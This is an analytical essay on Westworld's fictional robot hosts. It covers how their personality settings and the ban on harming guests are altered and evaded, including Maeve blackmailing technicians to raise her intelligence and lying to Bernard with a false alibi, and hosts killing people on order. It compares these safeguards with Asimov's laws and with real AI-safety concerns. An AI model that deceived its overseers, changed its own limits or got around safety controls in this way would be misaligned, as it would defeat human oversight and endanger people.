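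Her change probably also helps Maeve later, when Maeve needs a good understanding of people to persuade two technicians to risk their jobs for her. FilmBook notes how quickly Maeve sees that Sylvester's aggression is a front and that he will give in.

### Maeve changes her own settings

At the start of "The Adversary", Maeve picks a rough customer, insults him until he is furious and encourages him to choke her to death. She wants to die because dead hosts go to the repair rooms, where Felix works. She wakes up there and resumes her conversation with him.

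Felix tells Maeve that her mind has far more processing power than his, but that Delos controls it. He takes her on the tour that ends with the film of her daughter. When they get back, Sylvester walks in and threatens to report Felix. Maeve holds a scalpel to Sylvester's throat and talks him out of it.

Later, Maeve studies her own profile on a tablet Felix has stolen. Her intelligence score is 14, the highest Delos allows any host, and she wants it raised. Sylvester tries to dissuade her, as Wyrd Smythe quotes him: "You run a whorehouse, not an orbital launch facility." But Maeve knows he has been wiping hosts' memories so that other workers can have sex with them. He gives in, logs into her settings and hands the tablet to Felix.

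Maeve asks for slightly less loyalty and much less pain. Felix notices that someone has already raised her paranoia and self-preservation, and Sylvester can see that this person has far more privileges than they have. He panics and wants to stop, but Maeve threatens him again and tells Felix to raise her intelligence to the maximum. He does, and she shivers with pleasure. In David Cranmer's account, she says, "Dear boys, we are going to have some fun."

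SpoilerTV's review of the episode puts Maeve's new score at 20, six points above any other host. The scale always went up to 20, so the limit of 14 was a company rule that the tablet didn't enforce. Felix, who repairs bodies, breaks the rule with a stolen tablet and a colleague's login. Sylvester was already misusing that login before Maeve threatened him, and apparently nobody had noticed.

Loyalty has the same weakness. However high Delos sets it, it restrains a host only while everyone who can change the setting is trustworthy. Delos seems to have planned for technicians who make mistakes, but not for one who is lonely and likes talking to a host, or one a host can blackmail.

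The earlier changes to Maeve complicate her victory. Extra paranoia would make a host more likely to question what staff told her, and extra self-preservation would make her more likely to act on her doubts. Gizmodo Australia argues that Maeve became aware of the truth only because someone had already altered her. That is probably too strong, since Dolores had also repeated her own father's line to Maeve, and Maeve's old memories were coming back. Digital Trends reports that in the finale Bernard examines Maeve's code and finds that her escape was programmed too.

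### Whether the traits are independent

The tablet lets staff adjust one trait at a time, as if the traits were independent. Westworld Wiki doubts that they are, because meekness looks like the opposite of aggression, empathy might rule out cruelty, and strong self-preservation might leave little room for courage. The wiki suggests that the tablet could automatically lower one trait when staff raise its opposite. It also gives reasons why these traits might not be opposites. For example, a host could give way whenever somebody threatened it and still start fights.

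The effect of raising a host's intelligence depends heavily on its loyalty. Felix raises Maeve's intelligence and lowers her loyalty, and she uses her intelligence to plan her escape. If he had left her loyalty high, she might just have run the saloon better. So staff can't choose a safe score for intelligence without knowing the host's loyalty, and perhaps its curiosity and self-preservation as well. Twenty traits make 190 pairs, and "Chestnut" suggests that staff find out what a combination does by trying it on guests.

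SpoilerTV doubts that Maeve needed the extra intelligence. She grasps almost everything Felix shows her within moments, and she tells Sylvester that it took her five minutes to work out why technicians can switch hosts on and erase their memories. If so, her other two requests may have mattered more. Lower pain is useful to her because she has to die each time she wants to meet the technicians. The cap of 14 would then have given Delos little protection, because a host at the permitted maximum was already clever enough to get around the staff. After the upgrade, she later gains the power to command other hosts.

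Oddly, the definition of the loyalty setting also doesn't say whom the host should be loyal to. Hosts don't know that Delos exists, so loyalty would normally attach them to people in their storylines, such as a husband or a gang leader. Lowering Maeve's loyalty doesn't weaken her love for her daughter, as one might therefore expect. Her attachment to the girl seems to lie outside the matrix, or at least too deep for a small change on the chart to affect.

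In a Moviefone interview quoted by /Film, Thandiwe Newton, who plays Maeve, said that people are also programmed from outside, by their upbringing and education. She added that someone who had a traumatic childhood can decide to take out that program and behave differently. This takes most people years, but anyone with the tablet, including Maeve herself, can change Maeve's personality in minutes.

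### Dolores rewrites Teddy

In the fifth episode of the second season, "Akane no Mai", Dolores has a technician change Teddy's personality by force, as staff used to do to both of them. She is leading the hosts' revolt and thinks he is too gentle for it. He has already released prisoners she told him to shoot.

Teddy comes back cold and kills without hesitating, as Dolores wanted. Unlike the massacre at the army camp, this change comes from his settings, and Dolores has no more right to make it than Delos had. She loves him and believes he won't survive without the change, but he doesn't agree to it. Neither her motive nor her being a host makes the tablet any safer in her hands.

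The change removes Teddy's gentleness but not his attachment to Dolores. Delos wrote that attachment for a romance between a gunfighter and a rancher's daughter, and Teddy still has it after the romance and the park are gone. In the ninth episode, "Vanishing Point", he tells Dolores that she has made him into a monster. He says he could never hurt her but can't go on protecting her, and then he shoots himself in front of her.

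## The ban on harming guests and how it is broken

Doubling Maeve's aggression lost Delos some business, but it should not have endangered guests. A separate part of each host's programming, the harm ban, is meant to stop it from injuring people whatever its personality settings. Because guests pay to provoke armed hosts, Delos could hardly run the park without the ban.

### What the rule forbids

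The series seldom states the park's rules outright, and descriptions of the ban on harming guests differ. Westworld Wiki describes hosts as incapable of hurting any living thing that isn't a host, but further down the same page it says only that they cannot do permanent damage to a human. The entertainment website Pajiba mentions a line of code against killing guests.

The ban's wording determines which acts it prevents and whom it protects. Hosts that can't hurt any living thing can't slap a guest or swat a fly. If the ban covers only killing guests, hosts could break a guest's arm, and staff would have no protection.

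Hosts do hurt guests a little on screen. Maeve shoves a customer against a post, and soldiers tie up the Man in Black. In Pariah, a lawless town far from Sweetwater, hosts beat Logan (Ben Barnes), the friend who brings William to the park. Delos wants some of this to happen. Angela, the host who welcomes William, tells him that the centre of the park is safe and that the experience gets more intense further out. According to the wiki, even hosts at the edges can't kill anyone.

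These scenes best fit a rule that a host must not seriously injure a person. The rule probably covers staff as well as guests, because when Delos stages a test of it in the seventh episode, the host's opponent registers as human, not specifically as a guest.

But hosts also often shoot at guests. When the Man in Black interrupts a hanging in "Chestnut", the hosts there fire at him without hesitating. Refinery29's recap questions how they can do this if their programming forbids them to harm humans. Their bullets can't kill him, but, according to the recap, "the intent is clearly there." The recap raises the possibility that he is a host himself, but he is human, so this doesn't explain the shooting.

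The gunmen don't know that their bullets are harmless to the guest, or even that they are in a park, so they believe they are trying to kill a man. The ban must therefore control what a host's body does without the host noticing, rather than make hosts unwilling to kill people. In a gunfight the host shows no restraint, and only the ammunition protects the guest. Perhaps the ban lets a gunman pull the trigger because the bullets are harmless, but would hold back his arm if he had a knife.

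Blades are harder to make safe than guns, which can be loaded with safer ammunition. The blogger Wyrd Smythe supposes that hosts control their movements finely enough to cut a guest only lightly, and that the medicine of the 2050s repairs the damage. He expects Shogun World, where the main danger is swords, to allow hosts to inflict minor wounds. This is guesswork, but something like it has to be true if guests are to fight samurai and survive.

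### Bullets that only sting

The episodes show what the ammunition does much more clearly than how it works. SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Spoiler Review* points to "The Stray", where the bullets that destroy hosts leave only a bruise on a guest. When William asks Angela whether the guns are real, she replies, "Real enough, but you can't kill anyone you aren't supposed to," as quoted in *Westworld Season 1 Episode 2 Walkthrough and Explanation*.

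Nolan put the safety feature in the bullet, not the gun, and told Rotten Tomatoes that the American military trains with similar rounds. The terms of service on HBO's promotional Delos website, quoted by The Independent, attribute guests' safety to "proprietary safeguards related to bullet velocity". Under those terms, anyone who tampers with a gun or its ammunition is liable for any resulting death. Winter Is Coming's *How do guns work in Westworld?* (2016) asks whether this clause means the guns are real and could kill a human.

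Slow bullets would explain why guests are only bruised, but not why hosts die. The Independent and Jamal, in *Why Can't Guests Kill Guests In 'Westworld'?*, both consider the possibility that Delos gives hosts weaker skin. But the bullets also go through much tougher materials. Wyrd Smythe notes that the Man in Black fires a slug through a thick adobe wall and Dolores's gang shoots through the doors of a fort.

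Other fans thought that hosts might carry squibs, the small explosive charges that film crews use to fake bullet wounds. TVOvermind's *Turns out the Weirdest Part of Westworld Isn’t the Robots* rejects this because guests shoot through terrain to hit hosts, so Delos would have had to put squibs in the scenery too. The article says it is more likely that the guns detect whether a target is a host or a guest and fire more slowly at guests, which is also how Westworld Wiki describes them.

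Wyrd Smythe suggests that such a gun might have a sensor in the barrel that identifies the target, and a cartridge that then fires either a strong or a weak charge. The bullet would hold together at high speed and burst into dust at low speed. As evidence, he notes that in the first episode Teddy's pistol sounds almost like an air gun when he shoots at the Man in Black, but there is an ordinary bang when the Man in Black shoots Teddy.

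This is the best available explanation, but it has a serious flaw. A gun that sets its charge according to the target has to detect what the bullet will actually hit. If a guest were standing behind the adobe wall or directly behind a host, the gun would fire at full strength before anyone knew the guest was there. The theory also conflicts with Nolan's remark that the bullets, not the guns, make the difference.

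Jamal raises the simpler problem that if the guns are real and only the bullets are safe, a guest or a host could load one with ordinary ammunition. Delos's lawyers evidently thought of tampering too, but their clause only determines who pays for it.

### Permission to use weapons

Some hosts can't fire a gun. In "The Stray", Dolores tries to shoot and cannot, because by the park's later years a host needs what the wiki calls a weapons privilege. The same restriction left the woodcutter's companions without firewood.

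Delos controls explosives separately. Wyrd Smythe recalls that when the Man in Black breaks out of jail with Hector in the first season, the control room has to authorise the explosion. William, Logan and Dolores also steal a shipment of nitroglycerin, so Delos must either have a way to make even stolen explosives safe or use something that only looks like nitroglycerin.

These controls depend on staff being willing to refuse guests, and staff are rarely willing to refuse the Man in Black. While he is shooting his way through a village in "Chestnut", someone in the control room asks Stubbs whether to slow him down, and Stubbs answers that the gentleman gets whatever he wants.

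### The Good Samaritan reflex

Guests can also endanger each other. O'Keeffe, in *Westworld's Good Samaritan Reflex May Soon Fail*, compares the problem to "griefers", video game players who deliberately ruin the game for everyone else. A guest with a knife could do far more harm, particularly if he mistakes another guest for a host.

Delos uses the hosts' Good Samaritan reflex to protect guests from accidents and from each other. Most of what is known about it comes from outside the episodes. Nolan gave Rotten Tomatoes the example of a drunken guest heading for the edge of a cliff. A nearby host would steer him back without stepping out of the story. Nolan said that hosts are cannon fodder but also the park's "all-purpose minders". In an Entertainment Weekly interview quoted by The Independent, Joy described a bar fight in which one guest mistakes another for a host and tries to stab him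 in the back. A host gets in the way of the knife.

Joy added that all the animals except the flies are hosts, so no horse will buck a guest to his death. She admitted that accidents could still happen, such as falling off a cliff, though Nolan expected a host to prevent that.

HBO's promotional website makes the reflex sound more dependable. Its terms and conditions tell guests that "the appearance of danger is not the same as true danger", and O'Keeffe also quotes Aeden, the site's chatbot host, promising to protect visitors from harm. Delos is advertising a holiday, so these promises deserve about as much trust as other advertising claims.

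The series itself contains some evidence. When the Man in Black draws a large knife while talking with Ford, Teddy intervenes, and both Wyrd Smythe and Westworld Wiki attribute this to the reflex. If they are right, the reflex protects staff as well as guests.

The Independent doubts that the reflex could protect everybody. It asks how a host would stop a speeding bullet, what happens when no host is nearby, and whether a host sprinting to the rescue would spoil the illusion for other guests. The park's ammunition protects guests from bullets, but the other two objections are good ones, especially in a park so big that Logan has never reached the end of it. Nobody in the story seems to treat the reflex as a reason to stop watching dangerous guests.

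Westworld Wiki recovered a training exercise for Delos staff from the source code of one of the promotional websites. In the exercise, two women from a bachelorette party start shooting at each other. The bullets don't injure them, but the trainee must choose which host to send to calm them down. A handsome suitor makes things worse because the women fight over him. A missionary shames them into making up.

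Later, one of the women threatens the other with a broken milk bottle. If the trainee relies on the reflex and sends in a party of extra hosts to absorb the attack, seventeen of them die and another department complains. The right answer is to have a marshal lock the woman up for the night. When the two friends argue at the edge of a cliff, the trainee should send a wolf to scare them away.

This is a joke on a marketing site, but it explains how the reflex would have to work alongside the ban. Hosts can step in front of a blade as often as necessary, but they can't seriously hurt the person holding it, so changing the story around a violent guest is better than relying on hosts' bodies. The same site says that software steers groups of guests away from each other, which would prevent many fights.

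The exercise also gives a desired ratio of ten hosts to one guest, so that somebody is always around to help. This is hard to reconcile with the first episode, where Bernard's and Sizemore's numbers imply about 2,000 hosts for 1,400 guests. A ratio of ten to one would require 14,000 hosts. Perhaps staff try to keep ten hosts near any guest who is in trouble, but the ratio can't be right for the whole park, and on-screen dialogue should count for more than a website.

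### Dolores, the fly and the gun

The first person a host kills is Arnold, who arranged his own death. It isn't clear whether the ban existed in its later form by then. If it did, he got around it by rewriting Dolores's code, which he had full access to.

In the main story, the first sign of trouble comes at the end of the first episode, when Dolores swats and kills a fly on her neck. Flies are the only animals in the park that aren't hosts, so if hosts can't hurt any living thing, she has broken the rule. O'Keeffe takes the scene as proof that hosts can harm living creatures when they are not supposed to. The reveries are the most obvious possible cause because they were new. But if the ban protects only people, the controls haven't failed, and the fly's death is a warning to viewers about Dolores rather than a fault Delos needed to fix.

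Two episodes later, in "The Stray", she can't fire a gun at first, but she shoots Rebus when he attacks her in the barn that night. Rebus is a host, so she gets past the restriction on weapons without breaking the ban on harming guests. Westworld Wiki connects the shooting with hosts' perfect memory, which can bring back an old attack so vividly that it overlaps with the current one. This would explain why she wants to shoot, but not how she can, unless someone gave her permission or the restriction was never very strong.

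The wiki also lists Dolores shooting the Confederados, a band of Confederate soldiers, while she is travelling with William. Those scenes take place in the park's early years, and the wiki dates weapons privileges to later years, so she probably had no weapons restriction to overcome.

In the sixth episode, Jamal reports, Elsie discovers that someone has also tampered with hosts so that they can lie to people and harm or even kill them. Her discovery suggests that the ban is more a setting that can be changed than a basic fact about hosts. By this time, a host has already injured a staff member: the woodcutter knocked Stubbs unconscious.

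### Maeve's excuse

Maeve uses the Good Samaritan reflex as an alibi. After staff replace Clementine with another host, Maeve cuts the replacement's throat while reliving her fight with the Man in Black. When Bernard asks her to explain the killing in the ninth episode, she says, "A cognitive error triggered my Good Samaritan reflex." She claims the new Clementine seemed about to harm two guests.

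Tayag, in *'Westworld''s Good Samaritan Reflex Doesn't Apply to Humans*, thinks Maeve is lying to cover up her increasingly faulty mind, and this is surely right. Maeve killed a host, so she didn't break the ban on harming guests. Her lie is still clever, because the reflex gives hosts a legitimate reason to attack other hosts, and her story makes an alarming act look like too much concern for guests. Bernard would want to correct such an error, but it wouldn't suggest that she was planning anything.

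Tayag describes the memory as one of Maeve slitting the Man in Black's throat. He is still alive, so either she didn't cut him deeply or something held her back. If she cut him at all, her fight with him is another case of a host hurting a guest without seriously injuring him.

### The staged test

The clearest demonstration of the ban is one that Charlotte Hale and Theresa fake in the seventh episode, "Trompe L'Oeil". Hale wants to give the Delos board a reason to get rid of Ford, so they decide to show that his reveries have made the hosts dangerous. They choose Clementine because nobody would expect violence from her.

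They invite Ford and Bernard to watch. Clementine flirts with a man in the next room, who beats her savagely. She cries and doesn't fight back. Theresa stops the test and explains that the man is a host whom staff have programmed to read as human, according to The Mary Sue's *Long-Suspected Secrets Got Revealed In Westworld‘s “Trompe L’Oeil”*. Refinery29's *Westworld Episode 7 Recap* (2016) also describes him this way. Staff reset Clementine and send the man in again. This time she attacks him and smashes his head. Stubbs goes in and orders her to freeze, but she ignores him and comes towards him, so he shoots her.

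Theresa tells the room that memories left over from the first beating overrode Clementine's main rules and made her act on a grudge. Charlotte fires Bernard for approving the update.

Accounts differ on what staff changed in Clementine between the two beatings. TVmaze says that Stubbs reset her memory, in which case the test seems to show that the reset failed to erase the first attack. The Mary Sue says that she had Ford's update only for the second beating. Either version would be a sensible experiment if run honestly, but Bernard later tells Theresa that it was a sham. Fandom's *‘Westworld’ Recap and Reaction* says that Theresa and Charlotte manipulated Clementine's code.

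They may have done this by switching off Clementine's ban on harming guests. They could have got the same result by changing the man so that he read as human during the first beating and as a host during the second, which would have let Clementine kill him without breaking any rule. Fandom's account favours the first method, but nobody watching through the glass could have told which one was used.

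Either way, the fraud reveals a bigger danger than the software update Theresa blames, which Delos could remove. Two managers have just had a host's behaviour altered so that it would kill something it should have taken for a person and ignore the head of security's order to stop.

### Bernard and Theresa

Later in the same episode, Bernard leads Theresa to a cottage in the park where Ford keeps a private workshop. Bernard can't see the door to the cellar until she walks through it. There she finds a design for Bernard among Ford's drawings. He says it doesn't look like anything to him, which is what hosts say about things they aren't allowed to understand.

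Ford comes in, explains that he sent Bernard to fetch Theresa, and tells Bernard to deal with her. Bernard takes off his jacket and glasses and beats her to death. Afterwards, Ford mentions how much work they have to do on the new storylines, and Bernard calmly follows him out.

Bernard kills Theresa on a direct order from Ford, who built him. The scene leaves unclear whether Ford briefly suspended the ban or never gave Bernard one. Delos had no record that Bernard was a host, so no technician would have noticed if the ban was missing. In an interview quoted in CinemaBlend's *Westworld Just Confirmed One Major Fan Theory, And It's A Game Changer*, Joy said that Bernard did not want to kill Theresa and counted him as the scene's other victim. His reluctance did not stop him, so a host's fondness for someone does not protect that person if somebody else can give the host orders.

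Theresa was probably not the first person Bernard attacked. Viewers discussing the second season on the community site MetaFilter recalled him strangling Elsie while she was investigating the hosts, but they weren't sure she had died. Refinery29 points out that Bernard lies to Theresa earlier in the episode, so hosts can deceive people if somebody programs them to.

### How the massacre became possible

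The first season ends at a gala where Ford presents his last narrative, Journey Into Night, to the board. Dolores shoots him, and an army of decommissioned hosts comes out of the woods. One of them shoots the Man in Black in the arm. Frame Rated notes that the bullet draws blood, and Digital Trends adds that it makes him smile. According to Westworld Wiki, he had told Ford that he wanted a game in which the hosts would really fight back.

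Two things have changed at once. The hosts are now able to kill people, and so are their guns.

Frame Rated says that Ford removed the park's safety measures. Westworld Wiki, citing the first episode of the second season, says instead that he programmed the hosts to read all humans as hosts. On this account, he didn't need to delete the ban, because the hosts could keep obeying a rule against harming humans while harming guests they no longer recognized as human. The wiki says that this also made the guns deadly, since they no longer fired slow bullets at anyone.

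Other accounts don't confirm that humans were reclassified as hosts. Screen Rant's *Westworld Season 2's Deadly Premiere Twist Explained* lists what the episode reveals about hosts, including their computerised minds, the network that connects them and the return of their lost memories, but it doesn't mention humans reading as hosts. W Magazine says only that Ford may have written part of the rebellion into the hosts' programming. Until another account of the episode supports it, the reclassification is best treated as a fan encyclopedia's explanation, not as an established event.

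Still, the idea that a human could be made to read as a host fits much of what the series shows. The staged test with Clementine establishes that staff can do the reverse and make a host read as human. In The Mary Sue's recap, Teresa suggests that this is how Bernard worked among hosts undetected. Ford had also been editing what hosts perceive for years. Hosts carry out most of the park's land surveys, and he programmed them not to notice his cottage.

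The guns also offer some support. If the bullets themselves were harmless to people, as Nolan's interview implies, Ford would have had to replace the ammunition all over the park before the gala, but if the guns recognise their targets, he only had to change what they recognise. Wyrd Smythe, who worked out his theory of the guns for fun, also concludes that Ford altered all the guns, and thinks he authorised every explosive in the park.

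Dolores is the main difficulty. In the second season's first episode, a guest with a noose around his neck pleads with her that he and the others are sorry. She replies with the hosts' stock phrase, "Doesn't look like anything to me." She is punishing these people for what guests did to hosts, so she knows that they are human. "Reading as a host" would therefore have to be a label that the ban checks without her knowledge, rather than something she believes about them. The ban similarly lets a gunman shoot at a guest he intends to kill.

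The change also wouldn't give hosts a reason to attack anyone. Most hosts live among other hosts without massacring them. Ford supplied the reason separately, in his new narrative. The New Atlantis stresses that the plot against humans is a story written by a man with his own agenda, not a natural result of hosts becoming conscious. That leaves open whether Dolores chose to kill Ford.

### Whether one line of code was the problem

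In *Westworld Op-Ed*, Conn (2016) treats the park as a badly run safety project. She wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the dangers of advanced technology, two days after the first season ended. She notes that one man oversees the park and can update the hosts however he wants, without anyone checking that the changes are safe. The hosts show signs of remembering how people have treated them, and a character mentions that only one line of code keeps them from harming humans. Conn connects these faults to real concerns about AI: a single bad actor, small glitches that turn deadly, and a lack of backup safeguards.

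Taken literally, the complaint about redundancy is wrong. Even without the promotional websites, viewers can see that most hosts' bullets don't injure guests, that some hosts need permission to use weapons, and that Teddy steps in when Ford is threatened. Delos had therefore considered the possibility that a host would try to shoot a guest.

But several safeguards are only as good as their independence from one another, and these have a lot in common:

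| Safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Harm ban | The host registering a person as human |
| Ammunition | The gun registering a person as human |
| Good Samaritan reflex | The host registering a person as human |
| Plenty of hosts near each guest | The reflex working in those hosts |
| Weapons permissions | A list of privileges that staff can change |
| Explosives | Approval from the control room |

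If the wiki is right about Ford's change, the change defeats the first four safeguards together, because they all depend on who counts as human. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The change also makes the large number of hosts a danger, because they no longer have a reason to protect guests. The bottom two safeguards don't depend on who counts as human, but they are no harder for Ford to get around, since he can change a host's privileges too. Conn was therefore right about the weakness, even though Delos had more than one line of code.

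The heat-sensing guns in Crichton's film are closer to an independent safeguard, because they detect body heat instead of relying on Delos's records. They may not work in the series, though. Delos used to build hosts with metal skeletons, but it now prints them from living tissue. These hosts eat, breathe and bleed, and a gun would have trouble telling them from guests by temperature. As Delos made its hosts more convincing, it had to rely more on labels to tell them from guests.

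A skull scan might identify hosts better, because their skulls contain a control unit about the size of a baseball, but Delos doesn't seem to rely on such scans. Viewers on MetaFilter were puzzled that a DNA scanner in Charlotte's secret laboratory accepts Bernard as human. One guessed that it compares people with a list of known hosts and lets through anyone who isn't on it. If so, Ford could fool the scanner by leaving Bernard off the list.

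Conn's point about memory also holds up. She interviewed Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, about robots that learn by trial and error. He thought that a robot whose memory was not fully erased might learn to avoid people who had hurt it, and might even act in advance to stop them. The best illustration in the series is the similar story Theresa tells about Clementine's grudge. Theresa's test was rigged, but the danger she described was a reasonable concern.

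Glitches play a smaller part than Conn's list suggests. Dolores killing the fly and firing her first shot look like faults, but somebody with access to the hosts arranged Arnold's death, Theresa's murder, the attack on Clementine's opponent and the massacre.

Ford's unchecked power does not fully explain the failures. He did the most damage, but Arnold had used a host to kill before him, and Theresa and Charlotte altered one to win an argument with Ford, the board's own park director. Requiring a second signature on Ford's changes would have achieved little if it came from Bernard, who should have caught unsafe changes but was a host under Ford's command.

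The board knows that Ford has too much control. Charlotte tells Theresa that thirty-five years of data exist only at the park, and the board is afraid that Ford will destroy the data if it forces him out. So the board has Theresa smuggle the data out before it moves against him, and leaves him in charge of the hosts in the meantime.

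## The ban compared with Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known fictional rules against robots hurting people are the Three Laws of Robotics, and several reviewers used them to introduce the hosts. Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, first set out all three in *Runaround* (1942), a short story about a robot on Mercury. In order of priority, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
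2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the first two laws.

In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov placed a Zeroth Law above the Three Laws, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm.

Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats his fiction as a series of tests of a design and quotes him calling his robots "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Delos wanted pseudo-men, though Nolan told Assignment X in 2016 that the hosts were only supposed to be as lifelike as their job required, and that the last thing their makers wanted was for them to be smarter than people. Part of that job is to threaten guests convincingly,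 which the Three Laws would make very difficult.

### The laws one by one

The harm ban corresponds to the first half of the First Law but is looser. Asimov's robots may have to consider emotional as well as physical harm. Clarke describes a mind-reading robot that tells people what they want to hear because it thinks the First Law forbids upsetting them with the truth. Such a robot couldn't play an outlaw, insult a guest or take him hostage. In Westworld, however, host soldiers tie up the Man in Black, and the hosts in Pariah beat Logan.

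Asimov's robots can cause small injuries, but only to prevent bigger ones. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a little girl from the path of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. Delos, by contrast, lets hosts rough up guests because guests enjoy it.

In one respect the ban may be stricter than the First Law, which protects only human beings. Daily Kos' *Westworld ponders the value of life* (2016) explains that the hosts' core code stops them from harming any living thing. One of Asimov's robots could kill a fly without breaking the First Law. The article puts Dolores's killing of the fly under the heading "Three Laws UNSafe", which is shorthand for a robot whose safety programming has failed.

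The Good Samaritan reflex corresponds to the second half of the First Law, since it makes a host help a guest without being told to. But the reflex has to fit into the story. In Nolan's example of the drunken guest near a cliff, a host is only "more likely than not" to be close by, and it has to help without breaking the narrative. A First Law robot would break the narrative at once, because the law outranks everything else the robot is doing.

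Delos could hardly use Asimov's First Law, which also forbids robots to let people come to harm. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots with orders to guard people from harm follow them so strictly that they leave people nothing to do. Hosts like that would stop guests from riding horses or joining gunfights.

Hosts must obey staff but not guests. Asimov's Second Law originally required robots to obey orders from any human being. In a later recording, which Bartneck (2021) plays in the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics*, Asimov says that a robot must obey "qualified personnel", which is much closer to Delos's arrangement.

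He adds that nobody can order a robot to kill a human being. The ban on hosts differs here, because Bernard kills Theresa on Ford's order, so Ford could decide whether safety or obedience came first. Asimov's laws fix that priority in advance, and it is the same for every human who gives a command.

Self-preservation is a law for Asimov's robots but only one of twenty traits for hosts, and the script overrides it whenever a host has to die. Teddy, for example, is scripted to lose gunfights. In the recording, Asimov says a robot must protect itself because "it's an expensive piece of equipment". Delos can repair a host overnight, so it has less reason to make hosts protect themselves.

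Asimov didn't treat his Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, as fixed either. Clarke notes that it is stronger in the later novels on planets other than Earth, where a robot would question an order to destroy itself. But it still ranks below the other two laws. Delos has no ranking that would make a host with a high self-preservation score put staff before its own survival, which may be one reason the change to Maeve's score mattered.

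It is also unclear what self-preservation means for a host. Maeve knows that technicians will repair her, so she provokes a customer into choking her to death, even though somebody has raised her self-preservation score. She has more to lose from a memory wipe than from physical damage. If Delos defined self-preservation as keeping the body alive, a high score would make a host protect the part of itself that is easiest to replace.

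### What a robot intends and what its gun does

The main difference is that Asimov's robots apply the laws in their own reasoning, while Delos also relies on controls outside the host's reasoning. Asimov's engineers build the laws into the robot's brain so that, as Clarke explains, it should never occur to a robot to break them. The robot must still judge how much risk to a person is acceptable, and whose order to follow when two people disagree.

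A host gunman doesn't weigh a law against harming humans, as Asimov's robots do, before he fires at a guest he means to kill. The ammunition, the weapons permissions and whatever marks the guest as human protect the guest without any decision by the host.

In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley argues that people misstate the First Law, because a robot can only avoid harm that it knows about. One of Asimov's robots may therefore kill someone without meaning any harm. The hosts break Baley's version of the law in almost every gunfight with a guest, because a host may intend to murder someone even if it leaves only a bruise.

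This arrangement is valuable to Delos because its villains can mean what they say. But guests could also start dying without any change in the hosts. If somebody made the guns deadly, an outlaw robbing a saloon could go on shooting at guests just as he did the day before. One of Asimov's robots would have refused to shoot at them, whatever was in the gun.

Relying on the robot's reasoning has its own dangers. In Asimov's "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him", two robots, George Nine and George Ten, think carefully about what "human" means and conclude that they are the only true humans. The laws then protect them from everybody else. In *Robots and Empire*, the robot Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law, which he and another robot worked out themselves, and his uncertainty about whether he has helped humanity destroys his brain. An advantage of keeping some safeguards outside a host's head is that he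 can't reason his way past a harmless bullet.

The robot manufacturers in Asimov's stories don't rely entirely on the laws either. Clarke points out that they lease robots instead of selling them, so that they can withdraw old models after 25 years at most. Delos owns its hosts and could retire them at any time, but it has kept Dolores working for more than thirty years.

After seeing the first episode, the novelist Paul Levinson suggested in Vocal's *Review of Westworld 1.1* that successive versions of a host's programming may be leaking into one another, with the worst effects in the oldest hosts. He was partly right, since Peter Abernathy did recall material from his earlier roles. But Ford's reveries caused this, so age alone doesn't explain the breakdown.

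### Four of Asimov's stories

Asimov spent decades writing stories in which his laws go wrong, and some of these failures resemble those in the park. The reviewers who mention the laws don't match particular stories with particular scenes. The parallels below are interpretation, not evidence that Nolan and Joy borrowed from Asimov.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to a pool to fetch the selenium they need to repair the equipment that keeps them alive. Something near the pool is dangerous to robots, and Speedy's makers strengthened his Third Law because he was so expensive. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. He ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two laws balance.

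Speedy behaves as if he were drunk and quotes Gilbert and Sullivan. Calling him back doesn't work. The engineers put acid in his way to increase the danger, but he moves to a new circle. Finally Powell walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law, which outranks the other two, makes Speedy come to rescue him.

The closest parallel to Speedy in *Westworld* is the campsite where hosts argue for days around an unlit fire. In both cases the machines repeat themselves uselessly while their rules work as designed. But Speedy is caught between two laws, whereas the hosts lack permission to use an axe. A programmer could solve their problem in a minute by giving one of them permission. Peter Abernathy's outbursts of Shakespeare and Stein look rather like Speedy's Gilbert and Sullivan, but Peter's quotations come from an old role rather than from conflicting rules.

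The missing woodcutter might fit Asimov's laws better. If Frame Rated's guess is right, he smashes his own skull because something in his programming won't let him kill Elsie. That would put her safety above his survival, as the laws do. But he has already knocked Stubbs out by then, which a robot with a working First Law wouldn't have done just to protect itself.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), managers weaken a safety rule because it gets in the way. People at a research station work near radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but quickly destroys robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue people who don't need rescuing, so the station orders some robots with a weaker First Law, which forbids them to injure people but lets them stand by while people come to harm. When an irritated researcher tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among 62 others that look exactly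 like it.

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, sees the danger in an altered law that forbids a robot to harm people but doesn't require it to prevent injuries. A robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody without breaking this law, because it would know that it was fast enough to catch the weight. It could then decide not to catch it. Clarke concludes from this story that somebody has to be able to check whether each robot has the complete laws.

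The staged test of Clementine resembles this most closely, because Theresa and Charlotte also tamper with a safeguard for their own purposes, and nobody can see the change by looking at her. Their motive is worse, though, because they want the host to attack somebody, while the station's managers want to get work done.

Calvin's test is also much better than Theresa's, because it separates the altered robot from the normal ones. Calvin makes the robots believe that deadly radiation lies between them and her, then puts herself in apparent danger. The modified robot has learned to recognise harmless infrared rays, so it alone moves to save her. Theresa can't do this with her test, because she shows the audience only one host and doesn't tell them what staff have done to it.

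Calvin's argument about the weight also applies to the park. If the harm ban covers only injuries that a host inflicts directly, a host could lead a guest to the edge of a cliff and do nothing to prevent a fall. Only the Good Samaritan reflex would require it to protect the guest. Switching off the reflex would therefore weaken the ban too, even if the ban itself were left unchanged.

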